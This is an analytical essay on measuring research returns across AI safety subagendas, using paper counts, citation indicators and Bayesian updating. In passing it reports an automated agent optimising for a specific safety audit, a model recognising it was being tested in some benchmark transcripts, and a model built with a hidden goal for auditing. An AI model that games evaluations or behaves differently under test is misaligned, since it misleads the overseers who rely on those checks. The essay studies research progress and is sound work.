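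There are reasons for more optimism. If agents take over the measurable problems, people will have more time for those that can't be measured. Wen and colleagues also hope that a general way to train strong models with weak supervision would help agents with problems that nobody can score. Automated methods are also no longer limited to small models. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65 percent on a safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But the agent had optimised for that audit, which covered the same ten failures, so the experiment is evidence that automated methods can work on larger models but doesn't show whether they can handle harder questions.

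Researchers could partially test conceptual research by giving a model a conceptual alignment problem that was solved only after the model was trained. Specialists would judge the model's answers alongside human ones without knowing who wrote them. If they could not tell sound answers from persuasive mistakes, nobody could yet calculate research productivity for that kind of problem, whether people or machines did the work.

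## Differences between research agendas within AI safety

Researchers who look for jailbreaks share few tools with researchers who prove theorems about ideal agents. Jailbreak researchers can test an idea within minutes, while the theorists may wait years to learn whether an idea was useful. The two subagendas could easily be in different phases of the S-curve, and a single returns curve for AI safety adds them together.

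### How a total can mislead

Suppose a field has two subagendas, A and B, and each receives one more unit of effort at every step.

| Units of effort in each | Value of A | Value of B | Total | Gain in A | Gain in B | Gain in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 41 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 45 | 3 | 48 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 47 | 9 | 56 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 48 | 27 | 75 | 1 | 18 | 19 |

The total rises by 7, then 8, then 19, so the field seems to be accelerating, even though A, which still accounts for 64 percent of the value, is close to its ceiling. A funder who looked only at the total might pay for another unit of A and get almost no additional value.

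A funder could just as easily make the opposite mistake and leave the field while one agenda's returns are still rising. If agenda A gained 30, 15 and 5 over three steps while agenda B gained 1, 2 and 4, total gains would fall from 31 to 17 to 9, even though B's gains doubled at each step.

The total can also accelerate when neither subagenda does. With two subagendas, the return on new effort in the whole field is

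field's marginal return = s₁m₁ + s₂m₂

where s is the share of new effort that goes to a subagenda and m is that subagenda's marginal return. Suppose another unit of effort always adds 1 in A and 10 in B. If 10 percent of new effort goes to B, the field's marginal return is 1.9. If the share later rises to 90 percent, the return is 9.1. People have moved to better problems, which is real progress, but the rise has to stop once all new effort goes to B.

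### Papers by topic

The classification of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS assigns each paper one of 17 topics. Silva's count at ten conferences uses 19 topics. The table shows nine of the topics that both counts include.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Share | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | 761 | 34.9% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | 398 | 18.2% |
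| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% | 127 | 5.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% | 422 | 19.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% | 113 | 5.2% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% | 11 | 0.5% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% | 14 | 0.6% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% | 37 | 1.7% |

Robustness has twice the share in one count that it has in the other, and red-teaming differs almost as much in the opposite direction. Together, the two topics make up 25.1 percent of one count and 25.2 percent of the other. Both concern inputs that make a model misbehave, and the two projects seem to have classified this work differently. The combined shares match partly by luck, since the counts cover different years and conferences, but a trend in either topic alone would be hard to trust.

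Robustness was the largest topic at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. But robustness research did not shrink. Only 114 safety papers on any topic are from before 2023, so at least 184 of the 298 robustness papers are from 2023 or later.

Silva describes a different shift, from understanding models to attacking and constraining them. Different starting points probably explain the conflict. Silva counts attacks on image classifiers as reliability work, which removes much of the early robustness work from the safety category and leaves interpretability with a larger share of that category.

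*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field built from 323 dated events, includes yearly counts of preprints from keyword searches of a large preprint server. One search covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and related methods. RLHF trains models on people's judgements of their answers.

| Year | Interpretability | RLHF and related methods | All safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
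| 2021 | 69 | 25 | 351 |
| 2022 | 81 | 43 | 427 |
| 2023 | 125 | 275 | 890 |
| 2024 | 257 | 1,010 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 657 | 1,777 | 3,813 |

Between 2021 and 2025, interpretability grew 9.5-fold and safety research as a whole grew 10.9-fold. Interpretability did not grow unusually fast until 2025, when it grew 2.6-fold and safety research as a whole grew 1.7-fold. Each column comes from a separate search that misses papers without the chosen phrases, so small differences mean little. It is a coincidence that the number of interpretability preprints in 2025, 657, equals the conference total for all eight years.

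*A Genealogy of AI Safety* also compares papers with grants. It records only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, but about 37 times as many papers as that sum would predict at the field's average number of papers per dollar. The grant total excludes what AI companies spend on their own interpretability teams and the $50 million that the start-up Goodfire raised from investors, so the ratio doesn't show that interpretability has 37 times the usual return. Nobody can calculate a subagenda's returns elasticity without a record of all the effort that goes into it.

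### Four subagendas compared

Because a subagenda's position on the returns curve cannot be measured directly, the best alternative is to apply the same indicators to several subagendas and see which phase each one fits.

| Subagenda | Growth in papers | Building on earlier results | Agreement on problems | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Still rising after losing the lead in 2023 | Large, connected literature | Strong, with standard attacks and tests | Partial fixes |
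| Interpretability | Fast, especially in 2025 | Shared methods, one of them now in doubt | Disputed measures of success | Some useful audits and detectors |
| Scalable oversight | A modest share of papers | Some reuse of published methods | The same broad problem since 2016 | Good laboratory results, little sign of transfer |
| Agent foundations | Very few conference papers | Mostly on forums, by few authors | Shared problems without shared concepts | No agreed test |

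These entries are judgements. The column on building is the least certain because nobody has published an up-to-date citation study of any of the four agendas.

### Adversarial robustness

Robustness has the clearest feedback of the four agendas because an attack on a model either works or fails. In Navaie's pilot study, only papers on robustness or red-teaming reported worst-case tests. Robustness also had a connected literature years before language models became common, because thousands of papers on adversarial examples cited one another.

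Robustness research has gone on for about a decade, which is the best reason to think the subagenda is saturating. People still find jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers closed less than half the gap on two jailbreak tests unless their methods made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The field has also split into narrow specialities. A reader of *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020*, which describes a searchable database of papers, suggested dividing robustness into jailbreaks that require access to a model's internals, those that don't, and several other kinds.

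Language models, however, gave adversarial robustness researchers a new kind of system to study. Many lessons from image classifiers may not apply to language models, so researchers may be early on a second S-shaped curve. They can also test new defences against each published attack, which is a plausible cause of rising returns.

No robustness defence reliably stops an attacker who adapts to it. This seems to be because the problem is hard more than because the subagenda is still pre-threshold, since it already has tools, tests and experienced people. The older work on images has most likely saturated and the newer work on language models is most likely accelerating, although the evidence for acceleration is little more than paper counts.

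### Interpretability

Sharkey (2025) argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model, already has a paradigm. Sharkey described two waves of this research, the second of which has entered a crisis, and said a third may be about to begin. One reader objected that people who call the field "pre-paradigmatic" mean it lacks a *satisfactory* paradigm for the problems that matter, which could be true even if Sharkey is right.

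The crisis is easiest to see in sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that each feature matches a concept people understand. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful requests, including some disguised with jailbreaks that the detectors had not seen in training. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same internal activity, was almost perfect. A detector using a single feature could not fit its training data, and one using about 20 features fit it but was clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks.

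The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. They still found the method useful for spotting faults in their data, although Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results with simpler tools in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known features, and it recovered only 9 percent of those features.

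The linear probe worked very well and takes little compute, which is good evidence that this method is saturated, but progress on other methods could still accelerate. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that a newer Anthropic method, which turns a model's internal activity into text, helped to audit Claude Opus 4.6. The audit found that the model recognised that it was being tested in 16 to 26 percent of benchmark transcripts.

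*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* supports the view that interpretability is still in the pre-threshold phase. It argues that text explanations of a model can be made up, and that researchers judged by safety scores stop trying to understand the model. Interpretability may still lack its basic tools if the goal is understanding, but if useful detectors are enough, it has passed the threshold and is probably accelerating.

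### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight has been on lists of open problems since 2016, and nobody claims to have solved it. Researchers often study a stand-in for it, such as having a weak model supervise a stronger one. In one such experiment, Wen and colleagues' agents closed nearly all of the performance gap within days.

That result supports both the accelerating and the saturating phase. The agents' fast progress once the problem had a score could be cited as evidence that oversight research is accelerating. But so little of the gap remains that researchers can learn little more from this test, so further work on it would show saturating returns.

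The argument for a pre-threshold position is that one of the agents' methods worked well on small models but made no measurable difference in Anthropic's production training. If success on small models seldom transfers, the subagenda still lacks a reliable way to learn from its experiments, however well it scores on them. One failed transfer is not much evidence, but the value of the work depends on transfer, so the failure makes a position near the threshold more plausible than one well past it.

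Paper counts can't establish where this subagenda stands on the returns curve, partly because an outside event may have affected them. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power over four years, but disbanded it in May 2024. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* treats this as the loss of the subagenda's main institutional backer, although researchers rebuilt parts of the programme elsewhere. Any slowdown after that date could be due to OpenAI's decision rather than a shortage of good problems.

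### Agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations study, mostly through mathematics, how an idealised agent would make decisions and reason about itself. They publish few conference papers but post many of their results on forums, so the number of conference papers is a poor measure of how much work they do.

*Pre-paradigmatic*, a short statement by the research group Dovetail, comes close to describing a pre-threshold field. It says that researchers in its field agree on a cluster of problems but have no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods. Many of Dovetail's projects therefore aim to find definitions.

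One argument for saturation is that the research institute MIRI, which turned to this kind of mathematics in 2013, moved from research to communications and policy in 2024. We would expect such a move if its staff had run out of promising ideas, but it could also have other causes, such as a belief that the research would take too long.

There is little evidence of acceleration. Hardly any preprints used the term "agent foundations" before 2024, so a chart of preprints that use it would rise from almost nothing, even though researchers were doing this work before the term came into use.

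Agent foundations best fits the pre-threshold phase, but a flat curve may never turn upwards. The field could resemble quantum computing before its take-off, or cold fusion, which never took off.

### The 2022 map of alignment research

The isolation of foundational work was already visible in 2022, when a small team mapped the preprints and forum posts it had collected. A language model converted each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that documents with similar content received similar lists. An algorithm then sorted the documents into groups around common centres, without any topic labels. The team chose five groups because adding more brought little improvement, skimmed the documents in each, and named them:

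- agent alignment, on systems that act in an environment
- tool alignment, on systems such as language models that turn an input into an output
- value alignment, on learning what people want
- alignment foundations, on basic concepts
- AI governance

The foundations group contained most of the field's seminal work but lay far from agent and tool alignment on the map. Its output was also the most unequally divided among authors. This may mean that a few people produced founding ideas that others never used.

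Distance on this map measures differences in content and wording, but an engineer can rely on a theorist's idea while describing it in different terms. The gap was also partly due to missing data. The team had started from a bibliography made in early 2020, so preprints seemed to decline after that. Adding newer preprints removed the apparent decline and filled some of the gap between foundations and agent alignment.

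The map records the field before ChatGPT, and neither interpretability nor scalable oversight had its own group. Someone who had tracked those five groups since then could have missed the growth of what is now the largest topic.

### Drawing the boundaries

Classifications made for different purposes divide the same research differently, so an analyst could call one line of work neglected, growing or almost absent depending on which classification they use. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) sorted 61 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into eight approaches. It found few or no papers on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it, and did not expect companies to gain more reason to pursue them. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* treats model organisms as an active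 direction and lists several Anthropic studies from 2024 and 2025 under it. The three-conference classification found five papers on the topic in eight years.

Research communities can also draw boundaries that have little to do with method. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the several meanings of "mechanistic" to a divide between two groups of interpretability researchers. If an analyst counts only work labeled "mechanistic", the subagenda may appear to grow when the other group adopts the word.

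Selecting papers by citation avoids some of these problems. The database behind *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* began with about 350 papers, added some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and kept the roughly 3,000 that a language model confidently classed as safety research. The result still depends on the starting papers and misses research that is rarely cited.

For studying returns, the most useful category would include people who can use one another's tools, results and mentors, because these shared inputs make later work more productive. By that test, sparse autoencoders are probably too narrow a category. Every method eventually stops producing new results, so an analyst who divides a field finely enough will find saturation everywhere. "Technical safety" is too broad, since few robustness tools help anyone prove a theorem. Repeating an analysis after merging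 neighbouring topics can show whether its conclusion depends on how the topics were divided, as it would if a conclusion about robustness reversed when red-teaming was included.

### Ideas that pass between subagendas

Even a well-defined research agenda can spread beyond AI safety. Learning a reward from people's judgements grew out of safety research, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces the idea from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 to the RLHF methods now used to train commercial language models. The number of RLHF preprints rose 71-fold between 2021 and 2025, largely because RLHF was no longer specifically a safety topic. A list of safety projects might therefore show this subagenda shrinking just as its results were spreading most widely.

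Ideas also move between subagendas within safety research. In 2025, Anthropic researchers hid a goal inside a model and had others try to uncover it, which combined model organisms with interpretability. Smith and colleagues ended their study of sparse autoencoders by suggesting an idea for a different subagenda, that developers could use linear probes, which take little compute, to monitor their models for unsafe behaviour.

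Transfers of results between subagendas change the value of a marginal unit of effort. Suppose another unit of robustness research adds only 1 to robustness, but produces a test that raises the value of each later unit of oversight research from 6 to 7. If oversight then receives ten units of research, the robustness work has added 11 in total. The returns curve for robustness would include only the 1, and the other 10 would appear as rising returns in oversight. Readers could detect this by recording which papers in one subagenda could not have been written without a result from another.

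### When one verdict for the whole field is enough

Some decisions concern AI safety as a whole. A government dividing a budget between AI safety and pandemic prevention needs an average marginal return across subagendas, weighted by where the new money would probably go rather than by each subagenda's present size. If most new researchers would join interpretability, its marginal return should count most in the estimate, even if most past results came from robustness.

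A training programme may face a similar choice when its fellows have not yet picked a topic. Many subagendas can also be short of computing power and experienced supervisors, and relieving such a shortage could raise returns in all of them. But a researcher deciding what to work on next year, or a funder comparing two proposals, needs to know the returns in specific subagendas, and a judgement about the whole field is little help with that.

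## How to read indicators that disagree

A funder may find that a subagenda's papers are multiplying, that its researchers agree on the open problems, and that each new result takes more work than the last. All three signals fit a saturating field, even though they seem to conflict. Papers can multiply in any phase, and agreement is common in both the accelerating and saturating phases, so only the rising effort helps to distinguish between those two.

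### What each phase predicts

The table gives the usual pattern in each phase, assuming that no outside cause is moving the indicator.

| Indicator | Pre-threshold | Accelerating | Saturating | Phases it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | Few, or a burst of hype | Rising fast | Level, or rising through minor variations | All three |
| Citations per paper | Low | Rising | Level or falling | All three, if the field's size is changing |
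| Head count | Small, or growing on hope | Growing | Level, or still growing | All three |
| Co-authorship network | Separate groups | One giant component | One giant component, until people leave | Accelerating and saturating |
| Most-cited papers | Change often | Settle | Hardly change | Accelerating and saturating |
| Reuse of earlier results | Rare | Increasingly common | Common, often for small changes | Accelerating and saturating |
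| Agreement on open problems | Low | Rising | High | Accelerating and saturating |
| Time to become independent | Long, for lack of mentors | Falling | Long, for lack of posts | Pre-threshold and saturating |
| Effort per substantial result | High, starting to fall | Falling | Rising | Pre-threshold and accelerating |

Only the indicators in the last two rows distinguish the accelerating phase from the saturating one, and both require years of records. An analyst measuring the time to independence should also record why trainees are stuck.

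A co-authorship network can show that a field is declining if old links are removed from it. *Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution* (2010) removed old links for two declining areas of physics, fractal surface growth and self-organised criticality, and each network's giant component (its largest connected group of researchers) practically disappeared. But a network can break up either because returns fell or because funding ended.

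### Updating by likelihoods

How far a signal should change our minds depends on its likelihoods, the probabilities of seeing it in each phase. Suppose an analyst considers the three phases equally likely, then learns that the yearly number of papers has doubled. She puts the probability of this at 0.4 in a pre-threshold field, 0.8 in an accelerating one and 0.4 in a saturating one.

She multiplies each starting probability by its likelihood, which gives 0.133, 0.267 and 0.133. Dividing each by their total, 0.533, gives 25, 50 and 25 percent. The signal favours the accelerating phase, but the field still has an even chance of being in one of the other two.

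Next she learns that citations have doubled too. If she gives them the same likelihoods and multiplies again, the probability of the accelerating phase rises to 67 percent. If the number of researchers had also doubled, it would rise to 80 percent. But suppose one large grant doubled the number of researchers, who then wrote twice as many papers and received twice as many citations. All three signals would then have the same cause, so she should count them as one and stay at 50 percent.

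When two signals are partly related, the analyst should ask how likely the second is in each phase *given the first*. Suppose that among fields whose papers have doubled, citations also double in 95 percent of those in the accelerating phase and 90 percent of those in other phases. A doubling of citations then raises the probability of the accelerating phase only from 50 to 51 percent.

Double counting does the most harm when another indicator points the other way. Suppose the effort needed for each substantial result has risen, and that the likelihood of this rise is 0.2 in each of the first two phases and 0.6 in the saturating phase, regardless of how the paper count changed.

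| Phase | After the paper count | After adding effort per result | The same, with the paper count used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-threshold | 25.0% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Accelerating | 50.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Saturating | 25.0% | 50.0% | 37.5% |

The analyst who counts correctly now thinks saturation the most probable phase, while the one who counted the papers twice still favours acceleration.

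### Why papers, citations and head counts are largely one signal

Adding researchers to a field raises its totals of authors, papers and citations, because people write papers and papers contain citations. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, charted the numbers of authors and papers in two fields that failed, cold fusion and polywater (a supposed new form of water). The two curves were almost identical in each field, and Ackermann suggested that later studies could use papers to represent both. In Bettencourt and Kaiser's fields, a power law links papers to authors, so one can roughly predict either total from the other.

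*How are new citation-based journal indicators adding to the bibliometric toolbox?* (2009) looked for a few underlying quantities behind many measurements of 6,210 journals. One of these, representing size, had a correlation of over 0.9 with the number of papers and 0.77 with total citations received. Its correlation with the impact factor, an average of citations per paper, was only 0.14, and the impact factor belonged to a separate quantity. *Mining university rankings* (2019) found much the same for universities, where two quantities, one related to publication totals and the other to citation rates, explain over 88 percent of the variation.

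Citations per paper are therefore more useful for comparing established institutions than for assessing a young field, where rapid growth itself changes the average. *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* (Probasco and Schoeberl, 2024) selected 17 clusters of AI papers partly because other clusters cited them often. All 17 turned out to be at or above the 92nd percentile for recent growth among clusters of similar size and age, although this may partly reflect the rapid growth of AI research in general.

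*The Use of Multiple Indicators in the Assessment of Basic Research* (Martin, 1996) defends combining related indicators. A group's citation total depends on both the number of papers it has published and their average impact, so citation and paper counts do not measure exactly the same thing. Martin and a colleague compared observatories and particle accelerators this way, and the indicators generally agreed with one another and with other scientists' opinions. *Assessing Basic Research*, their paper on radio astronomy, treats the indicators as reliable only where they converge.

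That rule works for similar observatories in the same years, because an outside cause should affect them all about equally. It is much less reliable for a single field over time, because one outside cause can move every indicator in the same direction. Agreement among papers, citations and head counts would then show only that the field had grown.

One check is whether doubling the number of researchers, with nothing else changed, would raise an indicator. It would raise all three totals, but it would not automatically make people supervise sooner, make papers depend on earlier results, or reduce the hours behind each result. These last three indicators also come from different records, such as trainee follow-ups, careful reading of papers, and project accounts, so an error in one is unlikely to recur in the others. They are not fully independent, because better AI models could improve several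 of them at once.

### A scoring procedure

An analyst who has already seen the data can usually find a definition that supports a favourite conclusion. The following procedure makes that harder:

1. Fix the definitions, data sources and cut-offs in advance. "Reuse is common" might mean that readers find an indispensable earlier alignment result in at least 40 percent of a random sample of papers.
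2. Score each subagenda separately, because totals can hide opposite trends, and use judges who work in it. Martin's team interviewed about 120 British academics around 1990 and found that a typical one knew the work of six to ten departments, almost entirely within their own subfield.
3. Choose comparison fields of similar size and age, including some that failed.
4. Put signals with the same cause into one group, and give each group a single likelihood for each phase.
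5. Ask specialists what is missing. At a workshop that Probasco and Schoeberl held, the experts noticed that large language models were absent from the selected clusters, partly because papers appear some time after discoveries.
6. Write down what would change the verdict. For example, the analyst might agree to reconsider a verdict of saturation if the median effort per verified result fell for two years in a row.

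Polywater shows why the comparison needs to include failed fields. The yearly number of papers in major journals rose from 14 in 1968 to 94 in 1971, then fell to 4 in 1974. In 1970, an observer would have seen rapid growth in papers and authors, with several disciplines taking part. Anyone who had studied only successful fields could have mistaken this for the accelerating phase. John and Fritsche (2013) made a fairer comparison, between cold fusion and research on fullerenes, a form of carbon whose discovery led to a lasting field.

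The calculation also needs a separate entry for a dead end, whose returns never rise and which therefore fits none of the three phases. Bettencourt and Kaiser consider most new research directions to be red herrings, so the starting odds of a dead end should not be tiny, at least for a new subagenda. If a dead end has the same starting odds as each phase and a 0.8 likelihood of producing a doubled paper count, then observing that doubling puts the accelerating phase at 33 percent instead of 50, the same as the dead end.

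Comparison fields can also supply the likelihoods. If the number of papers doubled in 8 of 10 fields that historians regard as having been accelerating at the time, the likelihood of doubling in the accelerating phase is about 0.8. With only ten fields, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.94. In the three-phase example, the updated probability of the accelerating phase would be 38 percent with the lower figure and 54 percent with the higher one.

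The analyst should publish both results. In *Designing Indicators for Opening Up Evaluation*, Ràfols and Stirling recommend "plural and conditional" evaluations, which include several perspectives and do not present numbers as unqualified facts. An analyst estimating a field's phase could give one set of probabilities for a narrow definition of alignment research and another for a broad one. If the most probable phase changes with the definition, funders need to know that more than they need an average of the two.

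### When funders reward an indicator

Suppose a funder starts renewing grants based on the number of papers researchers publish. Researchers in any phase would then have a reason to split their results into smaller papers, and the likelihood of a doubled count might rise to 0.9 in all three phases. A doubled count would no longer help distinguish the phases, so an analyst who started with equal odds would end with equal odds.

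Martin argues that using many indicators makes manipulation less of a problem, since it is hard to manipulate all of them without also doing better research. That is true only if the indicators respond to different things. For example, a team that splits one paper into three, each citing the earlier ones, adds two papers, three citations and a longer chain of apparently cumulative work. An analyst can remove much of this inflation by ignoring citations between papers by the same team.

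Such tricks may also be rarer than people fear. The academics Martin's team interviewed worried about groups of researchers agreeing to cite one another, but none knew of a case first-hand. Those interviews took place more than thirty years ago, when citation counts had less influence on careers.

Rewards can distort an indicator even when everyone is honest. A funder who sees rapid growth may conclude that the field is accelerating and give it more money, which pays for more researchers and papers. The next count then seems to confirm the funder's judgement. Sandberg and colleagues mention the opposite effect in epidemics, where a gloomy forecast can prompt measures that stop it from coming true. To limit the feedback, the analyst can record funding alongside output.

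It also helps to measure the field without rewarding individuals for the result. Readers could choose a random sample of papers after publication and judge what each one depended on. Authors would not know in advance which papers would be chosen, and they would have little reason to embellish them if grant decisions didn't depend on those judgements.

### When the phase matters for a decision

Funders can't wait until they are certain of the phase. As Sandberg and colleagues point out, business and policy would be impossible if people demanded physicists' standard of proof for a discovery. Sometimes funders don't need to know the phase.

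The payoffs below are invented. Each is the value of spending the same grant in a different way.

| Use of the grant | Pre-threshold | Accelerating | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tests and software for the field | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| More beginners in the field | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Work on another cause | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A funder choosing between shared tests and more beginners should pay for the tests. They are worth more in every phase, so the funder doesn't need to settle which phase the field is in. The phase does matter when choosing between the tests and another cause, because the tests are better only if the field is accelerating.

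Based on the paper count alone, the probabilities were 25, 50 and 25 percent, which makes the tests worth 6.75 on average, more than the other cause. Adding the evidence on effort per result lowers their average value to about 5.8, less than the other cause, so the funder should switch. An analyst who had counted the papers twice would value the tests at about 6.6 and keep funding them.

The same table can be used to calculate the value of better evidence. If the funder could learn the phase before choosing between the tests and the other cause, the best choice would be worth 6, 9 or 6, depending on the phase. Weighted by the correct odds after both signals, these values average 7, compared with 6 for choosing the other cause now. Knowing the phase perfectly is therefore worth at most 1, and an imperfect study is worth less. If the study would cost more than that, the funder should decide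 without it.

How much the phase matters also depends on the size and length of the commitment. A donor who knows what a small grant would achieve today can ignore the phase, because the grant will hardly move the field along its curve. A funder planning a ten-year training programme needs to consider it, because returns may rise or fall a good deal before the trainees can supervise anyone.
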